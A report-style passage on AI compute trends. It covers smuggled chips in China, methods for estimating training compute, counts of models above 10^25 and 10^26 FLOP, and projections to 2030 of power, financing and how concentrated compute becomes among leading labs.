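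The evidence on smuggling is indirect and comes partly from public indictments. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate is somewhat higher than those of CNAS, a think tank, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter, although each median falls within the others' ranges. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. In trade data for those two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that this gap fits a pattern of smuggling. It also suggests that customs records can reveal some smuggled chips, but not any that nobody declared at either end, so the close match between the two methods could be partly luck.

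Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The cluster figure is from March 2025, before the United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 and official Nvidia exports to China paused. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has since become China's largest source of AI compute by rated speed, though its chips may perform less well in practice.

Neither the customs data nor the smuggling estimate includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow. The best figure for the share of compute inside China is about 10 percent, but the share available to Chinese AI developers is probably higher.

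### Estimating the compute behind a model

Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest industry clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. They could match only about half of the 25 largest known runs to a plausible cluster. Epoch AI therefore estimates training compute model by model, using whatever the developer has disclosed.

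The simplest method needs the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of tokens in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models.

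Where a developer has not disclosed those numbers, the hardware may give the answer:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, often around 40 percent. Epoch used this method to estimate GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

For many recent models, neither kind of information is public. Epoch then fits a curve between training compute and benchmark scores for models whose compute it knows, and uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. When Epoch tested the method by hiding known values and estimating them, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. An error of a factor of 2.2 can change the count of models above a threshold. For example, Epoch estimates that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro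 took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the true figure could easily be below 10^25. Epoch does not use this method for reasoning models, which spend extra computing on each answer and so can score higher than other models with the same training compute.

### Models above 10^25 FLOP

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. American companies developed 26 of the 33. Four came from China (two from Zhipu and one each from ByteDance and Huawei), two from the French company Mistral and one from Saudi Aramco. DeepSeek had none, although its R1 model drew worldwide attention that year.

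Epoch rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. All ten speculative entries belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the list is least precise for these leading labs. Epoch also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but that it cannot rule out.

The threshold matters because the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

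But 10^25 FLOP is no longer much computing. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and a month has about 2.6 million seconds. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization therefore performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

in a month. At 2024 prices those chips cost roughly $250 million to $320 million, which many companies and governments can afford. The 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could do the same work in about six hours. A rising count thus shows that more developers can train at the scale that was the frontier in 2023. It does not show who leads now, since a model just over the line counts the same as one that took a hundred times as much compute.

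### The projection for 10^26 FLOP

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times that of GPT-4. xAI trained it on Colossus, so the largest known training run took place on the largest known cluster.

There seems to be no published count for 2026 at either threshold, only a projection from May 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It first projects the compute of the largest training run, assuming the trend of 4.6x growth per year continues. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers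 will release each year and counts those above the threshold.

The projection for 2027 falls to about 10 models if investment levels off and only one or two developers stay at the frontier, and rises to about 80 if investment booms and more developers keep up. The projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. The list of 33 is less strict and has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, even though Epoch thinks OpenAI built both on an existing frontier model.

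If the median projection is right, models trained with 10^26 FLOP will soon be about as common as models trained with 10^25 FLOP were in mid-2025. A cluster the size of Colossus, running at 40 percent utilization, can already perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

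## Projections to 2030: electric power, money and the labs' share

In Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, a jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They expected electric power to run short first, then chips.

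### The power for one training run

The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but the power it needs grows more slowly. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt. It also expected runs to last three times as long, about seven months instead of 72 days. Together these changes cut the power by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

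27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

The longer run uses the same total energy, since it spreads the same work over more days. If developers kept the run to 72 days, they would need about 17 GW.

A single campus could probably get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. The low end is close to Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end comes from press reports about a campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning. The same assumptions convert power into the size of a run. Five gigawatts is about 185 times Llama's 27 megawatts, and each megawatt would do 24 times as much training:

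185 × 24 × 4 × 10^25 FLOP ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

One gigawatt of power is enough for about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in seven months, or 10^28 FLOP in two months, the shortest run Epoch considered. Epoch's own range for one campus is 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

A network of distant sites could draw on several regional grids. Epoch projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It assumed that the company with the most capacity would hold a third of the AI total and devote 80 percent of its share to one training run, which would give that run about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch put the range at 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

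Epoch's other limits were mostly looser: 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP for chip production, 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 for training data, and 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 for latency, the unavoidable delays between steps that must happen in sequence.

### The leading machine in 2030, and the record so far

Pilz and colleagues projected the hardware available in 2030 by extending the growth of the leading AI supercomputers. If that trend continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Its building would add about $90 billion. Running for seven months at 40 percent utilization, it would perform about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, so the two projections are consistent. The researchers thought the chips and the money were attainable, but 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they knew of no industrial site that used even several gigawatts. They expected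 developers to split training among several sites instead.

Growth since then has been faster than the 2025 paper's trend, which projected 500,000 H100e for the leading system in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had reached about 760,000 by the end of May, and expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. The record for compute at one site has grown 3.3 times per year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. That rate is based on only ten observations, and it ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times per year when Epoch varied them to reflect its margin of error. The comparison with the 2025 paper is also inexact, because the chips at one site do not necessarily work as a single cluster.

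Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects Meta's Hyperion to set a record of about 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100e. For one site to reach that size by mid-2030, the record would have to roughly double each year after Hyperion, which is slower than its recent growth. The 2024 projection could therefore still be met despite the pause, although construction at this scale is often late.

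Total power has also grown faster than Sevilla and colleagues expected. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the American share is about 72 percent, as it is for chips in Epoch's customs data, the United States already had over 20 GW. In their 2024 report, Sevilla and colleagues projected 30 GW for American AI in 2030, based on growth forecasts from utilities and analysts, an approach they called conservative.

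### Whether power, money or chips run short first

Some of Epoch's researchers now consider power a weaker limit. *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), by four of them, argues that power shortages will add months, not years, to construction times. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading data center, so a company that can afford the chips would still build if electricity prices tripled. The researchers assume that American AI will need 100 GW by 2030. Two manufacturers alone plan to produce over 200 GW of gas turbines by then, though much of that will go to other customers and countries. Data centers could also use spare grid capacity if they cut their demand at peak times. One study found that a cut of 0.25 percent over the year would free 76 GW, but nobody has tried this at that scale.

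The article appeared in a newsletter, Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls electricity the primary bottleneck. It argues that America has enough energy but cannot connect new power plants and data centers to the grid quickly. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In October 2025, requests to connect data centers to the main Texas grid totaled 143.5 GW, far more than the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. Such queues exaggerate real demand, since developers have withdrawn 72 percent of requests made since 2000, but the speculative requests also delay serious ones. Anthropic, which would benefit from faster permits, has also complained of "yearslong delays" in building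 data centers, power plants and transmission lines.

Both sides cite xAI's first Memphis data center. It could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on-site. Epoch's researchers take this as evidence that a determined company can get around the queue for grid power. Works in Progress regards such generators as a stopgap, because grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable. The growth of the largest sites through May 2026 supports the Epoch researchers' view for sites of up to about 1 gigawatt, but there is no comparable evidence for sites of 5 gigawatts or more.

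Epoch AI found that capex at the five hyperscalers has grown about 70 percent per year since 2023, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, has grown about 23 percent. On these trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This is an extrapolation from data ending in March 2026, and other reasonable starting dates for the trends put the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter. Oracle's capex had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

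A company whose spending exceeds its cash flow can draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five hyperscalers were still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of chips and buildings over several years.

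Labs have less cash than hyperscalers, so their borrowing is a harder test of whether lenders will finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's suppliers and landlords raised nearly $50 billion of debt for its data centers and chips. Anthropic announced its plan for them when its revenue was running at under $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for over a gigawatt of TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which sells the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not protect and which is repaid last.

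If these are the TPUs that Anthropic ordered from Broadcom, as seems likely, Anthropic will control them without legally owning them. The article concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit in the near term. But The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. The two may disagree partly because they have different companies in mind. Anthropic had fast-growing revenue and two rich suppliers willing to share the risk, while a smaller cloud company may have neither.

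Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4 times per year, while the number of tokens that AI companies processed was growing about tenfold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a growing share of tokens could come from smaller models. Even so, they suggest that the immediate shortage is of installed chips, whatever is delaying their installation.

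### When two labs grow faster than the world

The projections so far estimate the size of the largest training run or machine and reveal little about how concentrated compute will be. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine will grow by a factor of 2.5 per year, about as fast as chip sales have grown since 2024, so its share of the world's compute would stay roughly the same. The 2024 report puts one company's share of American AI power at a third, but that figure is an assumption.

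Concentration increases only if some companies grow faster than the total. In May 2026 Epoch AI illustrated this with OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the two labs have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years is then

20% × (4/3)^*t*

If the labs' compute and the world's kept growing at their current rates, the labs' share would double in about two and a half years and exceed 80 percent within five. It would pass 100 percent in the sixth year, so before then the labs' growth must slow or the world's must speed up. For the world's compute to quadruple every year, total AI capex would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

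The labs' growth could slow much earlier. Their revenue might fall short of what lenders expect, Google and Meta might keep more chips for themselves, or customers might switch to models that anyone can download and run. The result is also very sensitive to the difference between the two growth rates. If the labs grew 3.5 times per year instead of four, their share would take four and a half years to double and would be 43 percent after five. OpenAI's internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 suggests that growth may slow somewhat. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow about 2.5 times per year, compared with threefold growth in 2024 and 2025.

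Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar projection for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The leading lab's compute grows fortyfold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027, because the world's total grows tenfold, to 100 million H100e, and the lab's share of it grows fourfold. Dean assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would be the leader. The table compares the forecast with Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, as shares of all chips sold.

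| Lab | Dean, end of 2024 | Epoch, end of 2025 | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Google's AI lab | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| Total | 21% | 31% | 65% |

The total for 2025 almost exactly matches steady growth from 21 to 65 percent. Dean's world total for 2025 was also close, at 18 million H100e against Epoch's 20 million. The power forecast for 2025 was much further off, at 15 GW, half of Epoch's estimate. The 12 percent for xAI is doubtful because, in Dean's forecast, the company uses only its own chips and owns 9 percent of the total.

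The forecast puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 31 percent at the end of 2027. Applying Epoch's growth rates to the two labs' 18 percent share of running compute at the end of 2025 gives about 32 percent. This agreement is weak support, because Dean relied on some of Epoch's trends and gave feedback on Epoch's article.

Dean expected compute to become concentrated mainly among its users, with much less change among its owners. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would each own 18 percent in 2027, or 54 percent together, about their combined share at the end of 2025.

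### Whether gigawatt sites favor a few rich firms

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, The Information reports. At that price, the 9 GW machine would cost $450 billion. Few companies seem able to pay that much, and only Google, SpaceX's AI division, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have held the record for the largest site. But a lab can lease a site it could not have paid for upfront, provided that lenders and landlords believe it will keep paying. Anthropic uses the Amazon campus in Indiana that has held the record several times, and OpenAI shares a former record holder in Atlanta with Microsoft.

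A lab can also reach a gigawatt by combining smaller sites. The data centers in Anthropic's debt-financed plan total 1.43 gigawatts, but the five sites range from 168 to 430 megawatts, and several developers are building them, two through joint ventures. The plan could therefore use land, permits and grid connections that different companies already held. Google promised to cover part of the investors' losses if the rent stops, so the plan still relied on a rich company's credit.

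Distance is not a serious technical obstacle to training one model across many sites. Epoch AI calculated that a signal would take 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop linking major US data centers. At two trips per model update, a 300-day run could make 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per update, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the size projected for 2030. The links between sites would need far more capacity than a single network switch provides, but extra fiber costs little compared with the chips. According to Epoch AI, clusters that span several campuses are still uncommon, and developers have demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Inference, which Epoch AI estimates takes roughly a third of AI power, is easier to spread out because separate requests can run in separate places.

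Splitting a training run across sites makes it easier to find power, but the developer still needs the same number of chips. It helps most when a company already has many sites, like Google, which has them in 15 states. The total cost of the compute is therefore a bigger barrier to smaller developers than the size of any one site.
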